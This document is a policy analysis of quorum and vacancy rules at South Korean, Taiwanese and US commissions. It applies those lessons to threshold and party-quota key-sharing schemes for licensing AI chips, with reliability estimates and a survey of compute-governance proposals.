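In Spain and Germany, people whose terms have ended stay in office until parliament replaces them. Members of the South Korean and Taiwanese communications regulators usually have to leave when their terms end, and if politicians can't agree on successors, the seats stay empty. The quorum determines what the remaining members can do. South Korea's law set no fixed minimum, so two presidential appointees ran a five-seat commission, on and off, for almost two years. Taiwan's regulator needs four of its seven members for a quorum and has made no rulings since December 2024.

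### Five seats and no fixed quorum in South Korea

The Korea Communications Commission (KCC) regulated broadcasting from 2008 to 2025. It licensed stations and had a large say in who governed the public broadcasters, because it recommended directors for KBS, the national broadcaster, and appointed the directors of the foundation that is the largest shareholder of MBC.

The president chose two of the KCC's five members, including the chair, according to KLRI's English text of the *Act on the Establishment and Operation of Korea Communications Commission*. Parliament recommended the other three, with the president's party proposing one and the other parties two. Members could not belong to a party, so the balance depended on who had proposed them. With every seat filled, the governing side had three votes and the opposition two.

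The rule had two weak points. The president formally appointed all five members and could fail to appoint someone parliament had recommended. And a decision needed only "a majority of all the incumbent members". That meant three votes on a full commission, but on a commission of two it meant both members, and the same president might have chosen them both.

### How the commission shrank to two members

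Yoon Suk-yeol, a conservative, became president in 2022, when the liberal Democratic Party controlled parliament. In March 2023 the Democrats recommended Choi Min-hee, one of their former legislators, for a KCC seat, but Yoon never appointed her. Other members' terms ran out, and by late August only Yoon's two appointees were left. Choi withdrew in November. Parliament approved no further candidates.

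Both sides could accept this. Yoon's appointees could decide everything on their own. The Democrats would have had at most two of the five votes, so filling their seats would have made the commission look more legitimate without letting them win a vote.

The two-member commission made some major decisions. In February 2024 it approved a new largest shareholder for YTN, a news channel. Lee Jin-sook became chair on 31 July. Asia Business Daily's *Lee Jin-suk, KCC Chairperson, Approves Appointment of Public Broadcaster Directors* reports that she and the other member, Kim Tae-kyu, met behind closed doors for two hours that day to choose directors for public broadcasters. They recommended seven directors for KBS and filled six of the nine seats on the MBC foundation's board. The new KBS directors took their seats, and the board chose a new KBS president that autumn.

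### Impeachment as a way to stop the commission

The Democrats could not outvote the two members, but they could impeach them. In South Korea an impeached official is suspended until the Constitutional Court rules, so impeaching one member left the other with no one to vote with.

Two of Lee Jin-sook's predecessors as chair resigned before parliament could vote to impeach them, one in December 2023 and the other in July 2024. Their resignations let Yoon appoint replacements at once, whereas impeachment would have suspended them and blocked the seat for months. Lee stayed, and parliament impeached her on 2 August 2024, her third day in office, mainly over the two-member votes. The commission then did almost nothing for nearly six months.

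A second quorum rule nearly stopped Lee's trial. The Constitutional Court needs seven of its nine justices to hear a case, and three were about to retire while the parties argued over who should choose their successors. On 14 October the court suspended the rule at her request, according to Asia Business Daily's *Concerns Over 'Constitutional Court Paralysis' Resolved*.

On 23 January 2025 the court, which by then had eight justices, split four to four. Removing an official takes six votes, so Lee returned to work. Four justices read "incumbent members" literally and saw no violation because both incumbents had agreed. The other four would have removed her because they held that a commission designed for members from different sides can't deliberate with only two.

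Lee told reporters that the dismissal expressed the will of the whole court and that it had found the two-member system lawful. She also asked parliament to recommend members (Asia Business Daily's *Lee Jin-sook at work*). She overstated the ruling, because the court's even split left the legal question open. Her point about parliament was stronger, since it was complaining about vacancies it had helped to prolong.

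### What other courts made of two-member votes

Administrative courts, which hear challenges to individual decisions, were less sympathetic to the commission. In August 2024 the Seoul Administrative Court suspended the appointments to the MBC foundation, and the Supreme Court let the suspension stand in March 2025. The old directors stayed on, so MBC's management did too. In October 2024 the Seoul court cancelled a fine on an MBC programme because only two members had voted for it. In November 2025 it annulled the YTN approval, reasoning that two members can't decide by majority, since either one's objection blocks a decision.

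Some of these disputes lasted longer than the commission itself. In July 2026 the KCC's successor revoked an appointment to the MBC foundation that the KCC had made on 28 August 2023, according to Money Today (2026). The revocation followed a settlement through the Seoul court. A low quorum let the commission keep deciding, but for years nobody could be sure which decisions would stand, including anyone who had bought a television channel on the basis of one.

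### The new commission and its record

Yoon's protection for the KCC ended when he lost office. Parliament impeached him for declaring martial law in December 2024, and the Constitutional Court removed him the following April. Lee Jae-myung won the presidency in June 2025, giving the Democrats control of both the presidency and parliament. On 27 September 2025 they passed a law to abolish the KCC and replace it with the Korea Media Communications Commission, which started work on 1 October.

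Lee Jin-sook lost her post automatically that day. She asked the Constitutional Court to strike the law down, and the court agreed to a full review (Financial News, *Lee Jin-sook's Constitutional Petition Against 'KMCC Establishment Act' to Be Formally Reviewed*, 2025). By September 2026 she was a member of parliament for the conservative People Power Party and sat on the committee that oversees her old agency's successor. The Democrats on that committee passed a resolution urging her to keep out of matters that concerned her (서, *과방위, '이진숙 본인 안건 회피' 결의안 의결…국민의힘 퇴장*, 2026).

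MEA Tech Watch's *South Korea to Abolish KCC, Launch BMTC Amid Fierce Criticism* (2025) describes critics who called the change cosmetic. The membership rule closely resembles the old one. The new commission has seven members, of whom the president chooses two, the ruling party recommends two and the opposition recommends three. The real change is the quorum, which now requires at least four members to take part.

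That quorum kept the new commission idle for six months, because only the president's two choices were in office and parliament was slow to name the rest. The commission held its first full meeting on 10 April 2026, with six seats filled and one People Power Party seat still vacant. It cleared 23 items that day, according to DigitalToday (2026). By early June it had met 14 times and dealt with 86 items.

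In July the commission appointed directors to the boards of the MBC foundation and EBS, the educational broadcaster, and recommended directors for KBS. A 2025 law had enlarged these public broadcasters' boards. 서울신문's *방미통위, 민주당 추천 KBS 이사 4명 추가 임명 제청* (2026) reports that the commission also pressed for nominations to the seats that still had no candidates, so the boards now have a problem with unfilled seats similar to the one the commission had.

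On 21 August 2026 the commission failed to reach a quorum for the first time since April, again on the YTN case. It had planned to open hearings on the 2024 shareholder approval. The chair, Kim Jong-cheol, withdrew from the matter, which left five members, and the opposition's appointees refused to take part. With only three left, the commission shelved the item (박, 2026, *YTN 최대주주 청문 무산…야권위원 불참에 정족수 미달*). A week later, with a quorum again, it shortened the licences of YTN and another news channel by three months because neither had set up the committee the law requires for choosing a company president.

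If Kim had taken part, the boycott would have failed. The president's two members and the ruling party's two make exactly four, so the governing side can still act alone if all four attend. The new quorum protects the opposition only when a governing-side member is absent or has a conflict of interest.

### Taiwan's communications commission

No party may hold more than three of the seven seats on Taiwan's National Communications Commission (NCC), but the dispute over its seats has little to do with this cap. The premier nominates members, and each needs the approval of a majority of all legislators, or 57 votes.

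The founding law had let parties share the seats in proportion to their strength in the legislature. Taiwan's Constitutional Court held in *J.Y. Interpretation No. 613* (2006) that the cabinet, which answers for the agency's performance, must have the power to decide who runs it. The legislature then adopted the present system, in effect since January 2008, under which it can refuse the cabinet's nominees but can't choose its own.

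That veto became a serious problem in 2024, when President Lai Ching-te of the Democratic Progressive Party (DPP) took office without a majority in the legislature. The Kuomintang (KMT) and the smaller Taiwan People's Party (TPP) together held more seats. Four NCC members' terms ended that July, and the legislature rejected the cabinet's four nominees.

The cabinet kept one of the four outgoing members, Wong Po-tsung, as acting chair, so the commission still had four members. In November 2024 the opposition amended the law to limit members to two terms. Wong had to leave on 1 December, which left the NCC with three members, one short of a quorum.

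A former NCC chair, Chen Yaw-shyang, had raised the commission's quorum from half of the serving members to half of the seats set by statute, according to a Taipei Times editorial (2025). Under the earlier rule, the three remaining members could have carried on. A DPP government had nominated all three, so the commission would have looked much like South Korea's under Yoon.

In November 2025 the legislature rejected another four nominees by 60 votes to 50. The opposition had complained that the previous nominees leaned towards the DPP. A cap on party membership can't address that complaint, which is about people's sympathies. The opposition also remembered that in 2020 the NCC had refused to renew the licence of CTi News, a television channel friendly to the KMT. At a hearing in August 2026 one scholar wanted every nominee to say whether that refusal had been proportionate. The NCC can't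 refuse another renewal while it is unable to meet, so the deadlock suits the opposition in at least that respect.

The cabinet also bears some of the blame. The law requires nominations three months before terms expire (Taipei Times, 2026), but the cabinet submitted its list of seven only on 24 July 2026, a week before the last three members were due to leave on 31 July. On 1 August the NCC had no members for the first time since its creation in 2006.

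### What stopped, and where things stand

The NCC can't renew broadcast licences or make policy without a quorum. Lin Cheng-yu, a broadcasting scholar, estimated that more than 700 cases were waiting (王, 2026, *NCC人事案公聽會 學者：具適任條件應同意、懸缺已致民生決策停擺*). They included approvals of Bluetooth and other radio equipment, transfers of news channels and changes in shareholdings. Much of this is routine work that the parties don't dispute, and equipment makers have no part in the quarrel over CTi.

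In August the cabinet put the NCC's secretary-general, Wen Chun-yu, in charge of basic functions. Wen can handle matters that the rules already delegate to staff. This keeps the office running, but it also moves the work from a commission whose members need the legislature's approval to one official the cabinet picked.

Legislative committees questioned the seven nominees in October. The KMT promised to examine them strictly, and the TPP's leader in the legislature said the party would make sure they were not the ruling party's hatchet men. The DPP replied that the NCC needed commissioners, not party members (Newtalk's *立院下週審NCC人事案藍白喊嚴審 綠：須承擔恢復機關運作責任* (2026)). The nominations were still stuck on 9 November. When Wen came to the legislature that day, opposition members disputed his authority and at first would not let him speak (張's *NCC主秘赴立院備詢人事案 藍白質疑代理權限* (2026)).

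### The election commission, the watchdog and the court

Taiwan's Central Election Commission has a tighter cap, under which no party may supply more than a third of its members. The law allows nine to eleven members, and the commission needs five to meet. By December 2025 it had four, with local elections due on 28 November 2026.

This dispute ended in a partial bargain. In March 2026 the legislature unanimously approved the cabinet's choice of chair, You Ying-lung, who has no party affiliation. It also approved three other members and rejected three proposed by the DPP. Taiwan News reports that the cabinet then delayed the formal appointments, wanting to see "goodwill" from the opposition first, but gave way. The legislature rejected three more nominees in July. The commission could still work with eight members.

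The same politicians who left the communications regulator empty saved the election commission, most likely because their parties all had candidates in the November elections. Closing the NCC does a good deal of harm to broadcasters and importers but fairly little to the parties.

The opposition has been harder on the Control Yuan, a constitutional watchdog that investigates officials and hears citizens' complaints. All its members' terms ended on 31 July 2026. On 29 September the legislature rejected all 27 of Lai's nominees, according to Focus Taiwan's *KMT, TPP legislators reject all 27 of Lai's Control Yuan nominees* (2026).

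Seven of the 15 justices on Taiwan's Constitutional Court left in the autumn of 2024, and the legislature rejected every replacement that President Lai proposed. In December it also passed an amendment that raised the quorum for hearing a case to ten justices, when only eight were in office. Supporters said this would give judgments more legitimacy. I-CONnect, a blog on constitutional law, argues that the changes in effect paralysed the court. JURIST's *Taiwan dispatch* (2026) notes that Taiwan had no backup for such a deadlock, like the German rule that lets another chamber fill a seat.

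Taiwan's court, like South Korea's, set aside its own quorum rule. In December 2025 five of its eight justices ruled the amendment unconstitutional and resumed work, while the other three refused to take part. A court can do this because the rule is in a statute, but keyholders could not set aside a quorum enforced by chips that reject any licence with too few signatures, unless the designers had built in another way to sign.

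### Choosing between one side acting alone and either side stopping everything

| Body | Seats | Needed to act | With seats unfilled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korea Communications Commission | 5 | Majority of members in office | Two presidential appointees kept deciding |
| Korea Media Communications Commission | 7 | Four taking part | Idle for six months, then worked with six members |
| Taiwan's communications commission | 7 | Four | No rulings since December 2024, no members since August 2026 |
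| Taiwan's election commission | 9 to 11 | Five | Stopped with four members, resumed with eight |

No quorum protects a body with only two sides from both one-sided action and deadlock. When every seat is filled, a quorum that the larger side can meet by itself lets it act alone, as the Republicans did at the US Federal Trade Commission. A higher quorum lets the smaller side stop the body at any time by walking out. Members who belong to neither side can change this, provided that neither side picked them.

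A quorum that shrinks as members leave, like the FTC's, rewards a president who leaves the opposition's seats empty, while a fixed quorum, like the US privacy board's, rewards a legislature that refuses to confirm anyone. Yoon used the first kind in South Korea, and the KMT and TPP used the second in Taiwan. Each could claim, with some justification, that the other side had started the dispute.

Defenders of a high quorum hope that a shutdown will make the parties compromise. Taiwan's election commission is some evidence for that, but two years of paralysis at the NCC are evidence against it. South Korea's old rule allowed one-sided control without making the commission reliable. Parliament could stop the two-member commission by impeaching one member, and the courts later undid several of its decisions.

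## Turning party balance into a signing rule for keys

If chips are to reject any licence with too few signatures, the voting rule has to be part of the key. Cryptographers worked out how to build such rules between 1979 and 1990, partly with rival states in mind. Simple arithmetic shows how much cooperation between the parties each rule requires, and how often the chips would lose their licence by accident.

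### Splitting a key into shares

*How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) starts from a textbook puzzle in which eleven scientists want to lock up their documents so that any six of them can open the cabinet but no five can. With ordinary padlocks, every possible group of five must lack the key to a lock that each of the other six can open. There are 462 such groups, so the cabinet needs 462 locks, and each scientist must carry 252 keys.

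Shamir's method, now known as secret sharing, uses arithmetic instead of locks. Suppose a person, called the dealer, wants to split the number 7 among three people so that any two can recover it. The dealer picks a random straight line that crosses the vertical axis of a graph at 7, such as *y* = 7 + 3*x*. Each person gets one point on the line, called a share: (1, 10), (2, 13) or (3, 16). Two points determine a line, so any two people can work out where it crosses the axis. One person alone learns nothing about the number, because a line through a single point can cross the axis anywhere.

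If the rule requires three people, the dealer uses a parabola, which takes three points to determine. For any *k* of *n* people, the dealer picks a random polynomial of degree *k* − 1:

*q*(*x*) = *a*₀ + *a*₁*x* + … + *a*ₖ₋₁*x*ᵏ⁻¹

The secret is *a*₀, and person number *i* receives the value *q*(*i*). Shamir does the arithmetic using remainders after division by a large prime, so every possible secret is equally likely for anyone with only *k* − 1 shares, no matter how much computing power they have.

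For a keyholder body, the secret would be the private key that signs chip licences. Shamir's example is a company that signs its cheques digitally. Each executive carries a card with one share, and a machine that reads any three cards rebuilds the key, signs the cheque and destroys its copy of the key.

Shares can also change while the secret stays the same. That matters for chips like Petrie's, because the manufacturer wires the public key into the circuit and the matching private key can then never change. The dealer can add a share for a new member, or pick a new polynomial with the same secret and give everyone a new share. An old share doesn't work with new ones, so the body could replace a member without replacing any chips. However, if enough former members kept their old shares, they could still rebuild the key.

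The dealer also holds the whole key for a moment, which is a risk when the members distrust each other. Petrie mentions multisignatures, in which each party signs with its own key and nobody assembles a master key. But either the chips or a device that serves them must then recognise every member's key, which makes members harder to replace.

Shamir thought threshold schemes ideal for "mutually suspicious individuals with conflicting interests", but warned that a veto for every member "can paralyze the activities of the group". His remedy was to choose *k* and *n* carefully, so that any *k* of the *n* members can act and any *n* − *k* + 1 can block. Under a four-of-six rule, three members can block.

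### Requiring shares from each party

A threshold rule counts signatures without regard to who made them, so three Republicans and one Democrat satisfy a four-signature rule just as two of each would. *How to (Really) Share a Secret* (Simmons, 1990) proposed a version that distinguishes between groups. The paper describes a treaty under which an action needs the agreement of two members of a Russian team and two members of an American one. If every Russian agrees but only one American does, the action cannot go ahead. Replacing the teams with political parties gives a party-quota signing rule.

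One way to build the rule is for the dealer to split the key into two random-looking numbers that add up to it, one for each party. The dealer then shares each number among that party's three members so that any two can recover it. Neither number alone reveals anything about the key. Brickell (1990) showed in *Some Ideal Secret Sharing Schemes* that schemes of this type can be "ideal", meaning that no member has to keep a share larger than the secret.

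A signing rule can require a minimum number of signatures from each group, as Simmons's does, or cap the number that count from any one group. Tassa and Dyn, in *Multipartite Secret Sharing by Bivariate Interpolation*, write that both "protect democracy". A minimum stops the other groups from excluding a weak one, and a cap stops a strong group from dominating.

With only two parties and a fixed number of signatures required, capping how many count from each party has the same effect as setting a minimum for each. If a licence needs four signatures and at most two count from each party, two must come from each. A party cap on a commission's seats doesn't guarantee this balance, because presidents could comply with it by leaving the other party's seats empty. Empty seats don't get around the signature rule, because the licence still needs four signatures.

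The rules differ once there is a third group, such as members of neither party. Suppose a licence needs four signatures. If each group must supply at least one, every group has a veto, much as in the redistricting commissions of California and Michigan. If instead no more than two signatures count from any group, Democrats and unaffiliated members could supply two each and issue the licence without the Republicans. Under that rule, no group could issue or block a licence alone.

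### Four rules compared

Keyholders could not approve licences one at a time. A million chips with a thousand security blocks each, at two licences a day per block, would need two billion signatures a day. More plausibly, the members would vote at intervals, and machines holding their key shares would sign licences until the next vote.

The table assumes a weekly vote, members who all support renewal, and that each member can take part in 90% of weeks, independently of the others. In the remaining 10%, illness, travel, broken equipment or some other unintended problem prevents the member from taking part.

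| Rule | Opponents a united party must win over | Fewest members who can block | Enough signatures in a given week | A year without a gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any four of six (3–3) | 1 | 3 | 98.4% | 44% |
| Two from each party (3–3) | 2 | 2 from one party | 94.5% | 5% |
| Any three of six (3–3) | 0 | 4 | 99.9% | 94% |
| Any three of five (3–2) | 0 for the majority, 1 for the minority | 3 | 99.1% | 64% |

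The any-four rule works when four, five or all six members take part. Adding up the chances gives

15 × 0.9⁴ × 0.1² + 6 × 0.9⁵ × 0.1 + 0.9⁶ ≈ 0.984.

Under the party-quota rule, the chance that at least two of a party's three members take part is 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 + 0.9³ = 0.972. The chance that both parties meet this quota in the same week is 0.972² ≈ 0.945. A year without a gap requires 52 successful weeks in a row, so the last column is each unrounded weekly figure raised to the power of 52.

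The any-four and party-quota rules both need four signatures, but the any-four rule tolerates any two absences. The party-quota rule fails if the two absent members belong to the same party, as they do in six of the fifteen possible pairs. It therefore averages nearly three gaps a year, compared with less than one under the any-four rule.

These results depend heavily on the 90% figure. If members could take part 99% of the time, the party-quota rule would have a 97% chance of an unbroken year. A body with good equipment and full-time members might get close to 99%, but commissioners with other jobs probably would not.

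The two any-three rules have the best chance of a year without interruption, but they let a party act alone. Any three of six lets either party license chips without the other, and any three of five lets the majority do so, much as the Republicans ran the Federal Trade Commission. The any-four rule requires one member to side with the other party, and both parties would know who was wavering. That member would face the kind of pressure that the independent chairs faced in Arizona. Under the party-quota rule, two members have to agree, so bribing or threatening one person is less useful.

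Similarly, a thief who broke into one party's offices and copied all three of its shares could sign licences under either any-three rule. Under the other two rules, the thief would still need shares from the other party.

### The election that lost its key

A lost key share is worse than a missed vote because the loss is permanent. The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), a scholarly society for the people who design key-sharing schemes, learned this in November 2025. Its members were electing four officers and three directors, according to IACR's *Membership presentation* (2025). They voted with Helios, an electronic system that keeps ballots encrypted.

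Three trustees each held part of the key that would decrypt the result. Decryption required all three parts, so that no two trustees could learn the result or read individual votes on their own. Then one trustee permanently lost their part, and the association announced that it was "technically impossible" to obtain the result. Gutmann (2025) forwarded the notice to a cryptography mailing list in *When your security is too secure*.

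Cryptographers had worried much more about collusion than about locking themselves out, as heise online's *WTF* points out. The association apologised and reran the vote from 21 November to 20 December. It also changed the rule to require only two of the three keys, and the trustee who had lost the key resigned, according to NDTV's *World's Top Crypto Experts Lose Key To Their Own Election Results*. Commenters on Schneier's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* noted that two trustees could now collude.

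If each trustee had a one-in-ten chance of failing, the old rule would have worked 73% of the time and the new one 97%. The association could rerun its election, but a keyholder body that permanently lost too many shares would disable every chip that depended on them.

The party-quota rule is especially exposed to this, because if two members of the same party lost their shares, the key would be lost even if the other four shares were safe. Backups reduce the danger, but Shamir points out that each extra copy can also be stolen. It is better to replace a missing share immediately, while enough others remain to recover the key. The association could not do this because its rule required every share.

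### When a party refuses to sign

The table treats absences as accidents that strike members separately. Members of a party often act together, though, as Republicans on the Federal Election Commission nearly always did in votes on whether to investigate. If all of one party's keyholders withhold their signatures, the results change:

- Under the any-four and party-quota rules, the chips get no new licences at all.
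- Under the any-three rule for six members, the other party can carry on only if all three of its members take part. At 90% each, that fails in more than one week in four.
- Under the any-three rule for five members, the same is true if the minority refuses. If the majority refuses, the chips stop.

So even a rule that lets one party act alone becomes unreliable when that party has to do so. Vacancies also make signing less reliable. If one seat on each side of a 3–3 body were empty, both the any-four rule and the party-quota rule would need all four remaining members to sign, and about one week in three would end without a licence.

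When signatures keep chips running, a party that can block has a strong bargaining position because the licences expire without any action on its part. It has reason to hold out if it expects a concession worth more than its own losses from the shutdown. Those losses may be small if the chips mostly serve industries and regions that support the other party. A party whose supporters want AI development to stop might not count the shutdown as a loss at all.

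The demands need not concern AI, either. In Spain, the People's Party suspended talks about the judicial council because of a plan to change the crime of sedition. A party that could switch off a country's data centres might ask for changes to the budget.

Some people would accept this risk to have the veto. If the most capable AI systems could help a government spy on its opponents or keep itself in power, it may be better that the chips run only while both parties agree. Hospitals and others that rely on the chips for ordinary work would answer that they had no part in the dispute and would suffer most of the harm. The two sides disagree partly about whether a sudden stop is more dangerous than a party that can use the chips without its rival's consent.

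### Needing signatures to stop

The opposite arrangement would keep the chips running unless the keyholders agreed to stop them. A deadlock would then leave the chips running, and a party that wanted them stopped would have to persuade its opponents. But Petrie's chips can't receive an "off" command, so designers would have to turn a rule about stopping into a rule about who can renew.

For any rule about which groups can act, Tassa and Dyn define a "dual" rule, which a group satisfies if the people outside it could not act without it. The dual therefore lists the groups that can block. If two members of either party can block renewal, it takes two signatures from each party to renew. Conversely, if any two members of the same party can renew, stopping the chips takes refusals from at least two members of each party.

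Under the table's assumptions, if any two members of the same party could renew, renewal would succeed in 99.9% of weeks, with a 96% chance of a full year without a gap. If one party refused to sign, the other could still renew in 97% of weeks, so neither party could threaten a shutdown.

It would also let each party keep every chip running over the other's objections. If the keyholders learned that a system running on those chips was dangerous, three members of one party could stop it only by persuading at least two of their opponents. In a body with two disciplined parties, the choice of rule determines whether a tie stops the chips or lets them run.

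### How Congress decides ties at the trade commission

Legislators can make that choice explicitly, as Congress did for the US International Trade Commission (ITC), which has the same even split as the Federal Election Commission. Among other things, the ITC decides whether imports that foreign companies sell unfairly cheaply, or that foreign governments subsidise, are harming an American industry. If so, importers usually have to pay extra duties. Under *Title 19—Customs Duties* of the U.S. Code, a commission that divides evenly on this question "shall be deemed to have made an affirmative determination", so a tie favours the American industry.

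In July 2015 the commissioners split three to three along party lines over tyres from China. The tie counted as a finding of injury, a victory for the United Steelworkers union, according to International Economic Law and Policy Blog's *Tie Votes at the ITC and WTO* (2015).

The rule can reverse a result without anyone changing their mind. In a case about steel pipes from Sweden, the commission at first found no injury. A court sent the case back, and by then two commissioners had left. The three who remained voted as before, and a new member voted to find injury. The vote was now two to two, which counted as a finding of injury (*Trent Tube Div., Crucible Materials Corp. v. Avesta Sandvik Tube AB*).

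Congress has set different default outcomes for tied votes on different questions. In 1953 the Senate received a bill that would have enlarged the commission, according to the Senate Finance Committee's *Trade Agreements Extension Act of 1953* (1953). The law that passed kept six members and specified what should happen when they tie. The tie rule for unfairly cheap imports came a few years later, in a House-Senate compromise that appears in the Senate Finance Committee's *Antidumping Act, 1921*.

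The rules now work as follows:

- If the question is whether unfairly cheap or subsidised imports have caused injury, a tie means yes.
- If the question is whether a surge in imports has caused serious injury, even though nobody has traded unfairly, the president may adopt either side's answer. The commissioners split evenly in this way over steel, in the dispute behind *Corus Group v. International Trade Commission*.
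- If the question is whether to open an investigation or hold hearings, half of the votes are enough.

Under the last rule, which is in the U.S. Code, three of the six commissioners at the International Trade Commission can start an investigation, whereas three at the Federal Election Commission can prevent one.

The choices are the same as in the table. If any three of six keyholders can approve a renewal, a tie counts as a yes, as it does under the ITC's injury rule, but if four must sign, it counts as a no. The ITC counts only the commissioners who vote, so two to two is also a tie. A signing scheme counts only the signatures it receives, so a refusal has the same effect as an absence.

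Setting the default in advance doesn't make it neutral. Indonesia complained to the World Trade Organization that treating ties as a yes was unfair when the only question was whether imports threatened to cause injury, because international rules require "special care" in those cases (the same blog's *Tie Votes at the ITC* (2015)). Still, everyone knows beforehand what a tie will mean under the ITC rule, which is an advantage over a rule that leaves the commission unable to decide.

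It may also reduce the temptation to leave seats empty. In July 2026 the Senate confirmed five ITC commissioners by voice vote, filling the commission for the first time since 2022 (Robertson, 2026, *Senate confirms five USITC commissioners with agency now at full strength*). Three Democrats and three Republicans now serve (USITC, *Commissioners*). President Trump nominated at least one of the Democrats that June, while the election commission still had no quorum. The seats may have been filled for other reasons, including the importance of trade cases to the administration.

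### Different thresholds for starting and stopping

A keyholder body could follow the ITC and use different signing rules for different decisions. Licensing new chips might take two signatures from each party, while renewing licences for chips already in use might take only two, both from the same party. New data centres would then wait for an agreement, and existing ones would keep running until both parties agreed to stop them. A party could still bargain by holding up new data centres, but not by threatening to shut down computers already in use, such as a hospital's.

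The chips could not enforce this distinction themselves, because in Petrie's main design a security block's allowance resets to zero whenever the chip powers on, so the block cannot distinguish a renewal from a first licence. The keyholders' signing machines would have to keep a register of approved chips, and the parties would have to trust it. Alternatively, the manufacturer could use different keys for different batches of chips, which Petrie suggests as a way to limit the damage from a stolen key. A new batch would need a party-quota signature from the key for new chips before it moved to the renewal rule, but that would require a more complicated circuit.

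A stronger objection to the policy is that companies can train more capable models on the chips they already have. A rule that protects existing chips from a shutdown also protects any later use of them, including training a dangerous AI system.

### Substitutes

Substitute keyholders would prevent most accidental deadlocks. If each party had five keyholders instead of three, and the rule still required two signatures from each party, the chance of getting enough signatures in a given week would rise from 94.5% to 99.9%, under the same 90% assumption. The chance of getting them every week for a year would rise from 5% to 95%.

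The substitutes would have to come from the same party as the person they replaced. Simmons (1990), in *Prepositioned Shared Secret and/or Shared Control Schemes*, makes this point about treaties, where one country's team can't stand in for the other's. The paper also describes a way to distribute shares that don't work until someone activates them. In its example, twelve officers at a missile battery hold shares in advance, but can't launch anything even if all twelve cooperate. In an emergency, a superior commander sends one more piece of information, and any two of the officers can then launch.

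A party could give its substitutes inactive shares of this kind and activate them if a keyholder fell ill. That would leave fewer working shares to steal in normal times. But if the president or a leader of the other party held the piece needed for activation, they could decide whether the substitutes' shares ever became active.

Withdrawing the substitutes' power afterwards is harder. Simmons's solution is to change the code the missile accepts each time a commander activates the shares and then recalls them. Chips with a permanently wired public key can't change which key they accept, so the other keyholders would have to replace their own shares instead. This would work only if nobody had rebuilt the whole key in the meantime.

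More keyholders also give an attacker more people to bribe, threaten or steal from. Substitutes don't help when a party refuses to sign, because they belong to the same party. A larger team might even make party discipline easier to break, since the other side would need to persuade any two of five members rather than two of three.

### Longer licences

The simplest way to keep the chips running through a missed vote is to make each licence last longer than the time between votes. If licences lasted two weeks and the keyholders still voted every week, the chips would stop only after two failed votes in a row. The chance of a year without a stoppage would rise from 5% to about 86% under the party-quota rule, and from 44% to about 99% under the any-four rule. Petrie lets licences last for days so that a broken connection doesn't stop the chips, and the same reasoning applies when a keyholder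 is in hospital.

Longer licences would do much less about a real deadlock. Germany's parties took eleven weeks to elect constitutional judges after the failed vote of July 2025, and Spain's dispute lasted more than five years. Licences long enough to outlast such disputes would give the keyholders little control, because they can't recall a licence once they have issued it. If they agreed in an emergency to stop the chips, they could still have to wait up to three months for a three-month licence to expire.

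A long licence also gives less protection than it seems to. It allows a set number of operations rather than expiring on a date, so an idle chip keeps its allowance, and its owner could use it after other chips have stopped. Restarting a chip erases the whole allowance, and the owner has to ask for a new licence. During a deadlock, a power cut could therefore shut down a data centre whose licences still had weeks of use left.

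## Who would appoint and remove the keyholders

A signing rule sets how many signatures a licence needs, but someone must also choose the signers and be able to replace them. Proposals for governing AI chips cover this only briefly. Recent American AI bills cover appointments in more detail, although none of the bodies in them would hold keys.

### Who holds authority in the existing proposals

Aarne and Petrie would give authority to "approvers", meaning major states or groups of states. The manufacturer would put each approver's public key into the chip during assembly. Smaller states could share one approver's place, and a few large companies might have enough leverage to negotiate a vote.

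Aarne and Petrie also consider a voting system in which some states have more votes than others. They doubt that a major state would accept this system without enough votes to block new rules on its own, because the others could combine against it, for example by slowing down the type of chip that state relies on. A country could split its votes among several independent representatives, but they expect governments to make those representatives vote as a bloc.

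According to Coinlive, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed another version in January 2025: a worldwide "soft pause" that would work through industrial hardware. In the more advanced form, large-scale AI hardware would run only if three international bodies, at least one of them without military ties, all provided signatures every week. The signatures would not be specific to any chip, so the bodies would have to authorize all the chips or none.

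That feature would stop the keyholders from switching off only their opponents' chips, but it would also mean that any refusal would shut down chips worldwide. If each body met the weekly deadline 90% of the time, the chips would stop in more than one week in four, though a body with permanent staff should do better.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button" that would use chip licences, among other tools, to block training runs above a set amount of computation. An expert panel would meet regularly to revise the limit, and regulators could change it quickly, as the European Commission can under the EU's AI Act without a full vote of parliament.

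Proposals for international control are modelled on the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties, under which member states hold authority. The chemical weapons organisation has a 41-member executive council with a fixed number of seats for each region, which is the closest international equivalent of a partisan-balance requirement. Substantive decisions need the votes of two-thirds of the members.

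Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, considers how a small group could use very capable AI to seize power, for instance by replacing soldiers and officials with systems that obey one leader. It recommends that orders to military AI go through several officials or need several approvals, possibly with a judicial veto. Training projects that use a lot of computing power could need more people's approval than small ones. Developers would also share information about their systems' capabilities with legislators from all the major parties.

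Those legislators would see the information but would not hold a key. None of these four proposals divides the keys between political parties. A party-quota signing rule for AI chips is an extrapolation from commission law, and nobody has worked out its institutional details.

### The bodies in American bills

The nearest American precedent for party seats in AI policy is the National AI Commission Act of 2023, a bill that never became law. Its lead sponsor was Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman. The bill would have created a 20-member commission, with each party choosing half the members, to recommend how the United States should regulate AI. If the commission had tied, the country would have gone without a recommendation.

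Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, proposed a different kind of board, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Board, in the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*. The commerce and treasury secretaries and the heads of the federal standards institute, the cybersecurity agency and the National Security Agency would each choose at least one member. The commerce secretary would also add experts from outside government. The bill sets no total number of members and no party limit. All five officials work for the president, so one party could choose the whole board.

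Members would serve up to three years and could serve a second term. If a member left early, the chair would nominate someone with a similar background and the other members would vote on the nominee. A board that fills its own vacancies doesn't depend on the Senate, but its first majority can keep choosing people like itself.

The bill requires the removal of members who break the conflict-of-interest policy. It also removes any member whom the commerce secretary bars from classified information, which gives the secretary an indirect way to dismiss members.

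The board would decide by a majority of those present and voting, and would set its own quorum. The bill has no rule for ties, so a tied motion would presumably fail. A tie would matter little, because the board would only design tests and write best practices. The bill's main requirement is that developers give the NSA access to their most capable models at least 21 days before release. They would not need the government's approval, as the law firm King & Spalding notes in *From voluntary engagement to mandatory access*.

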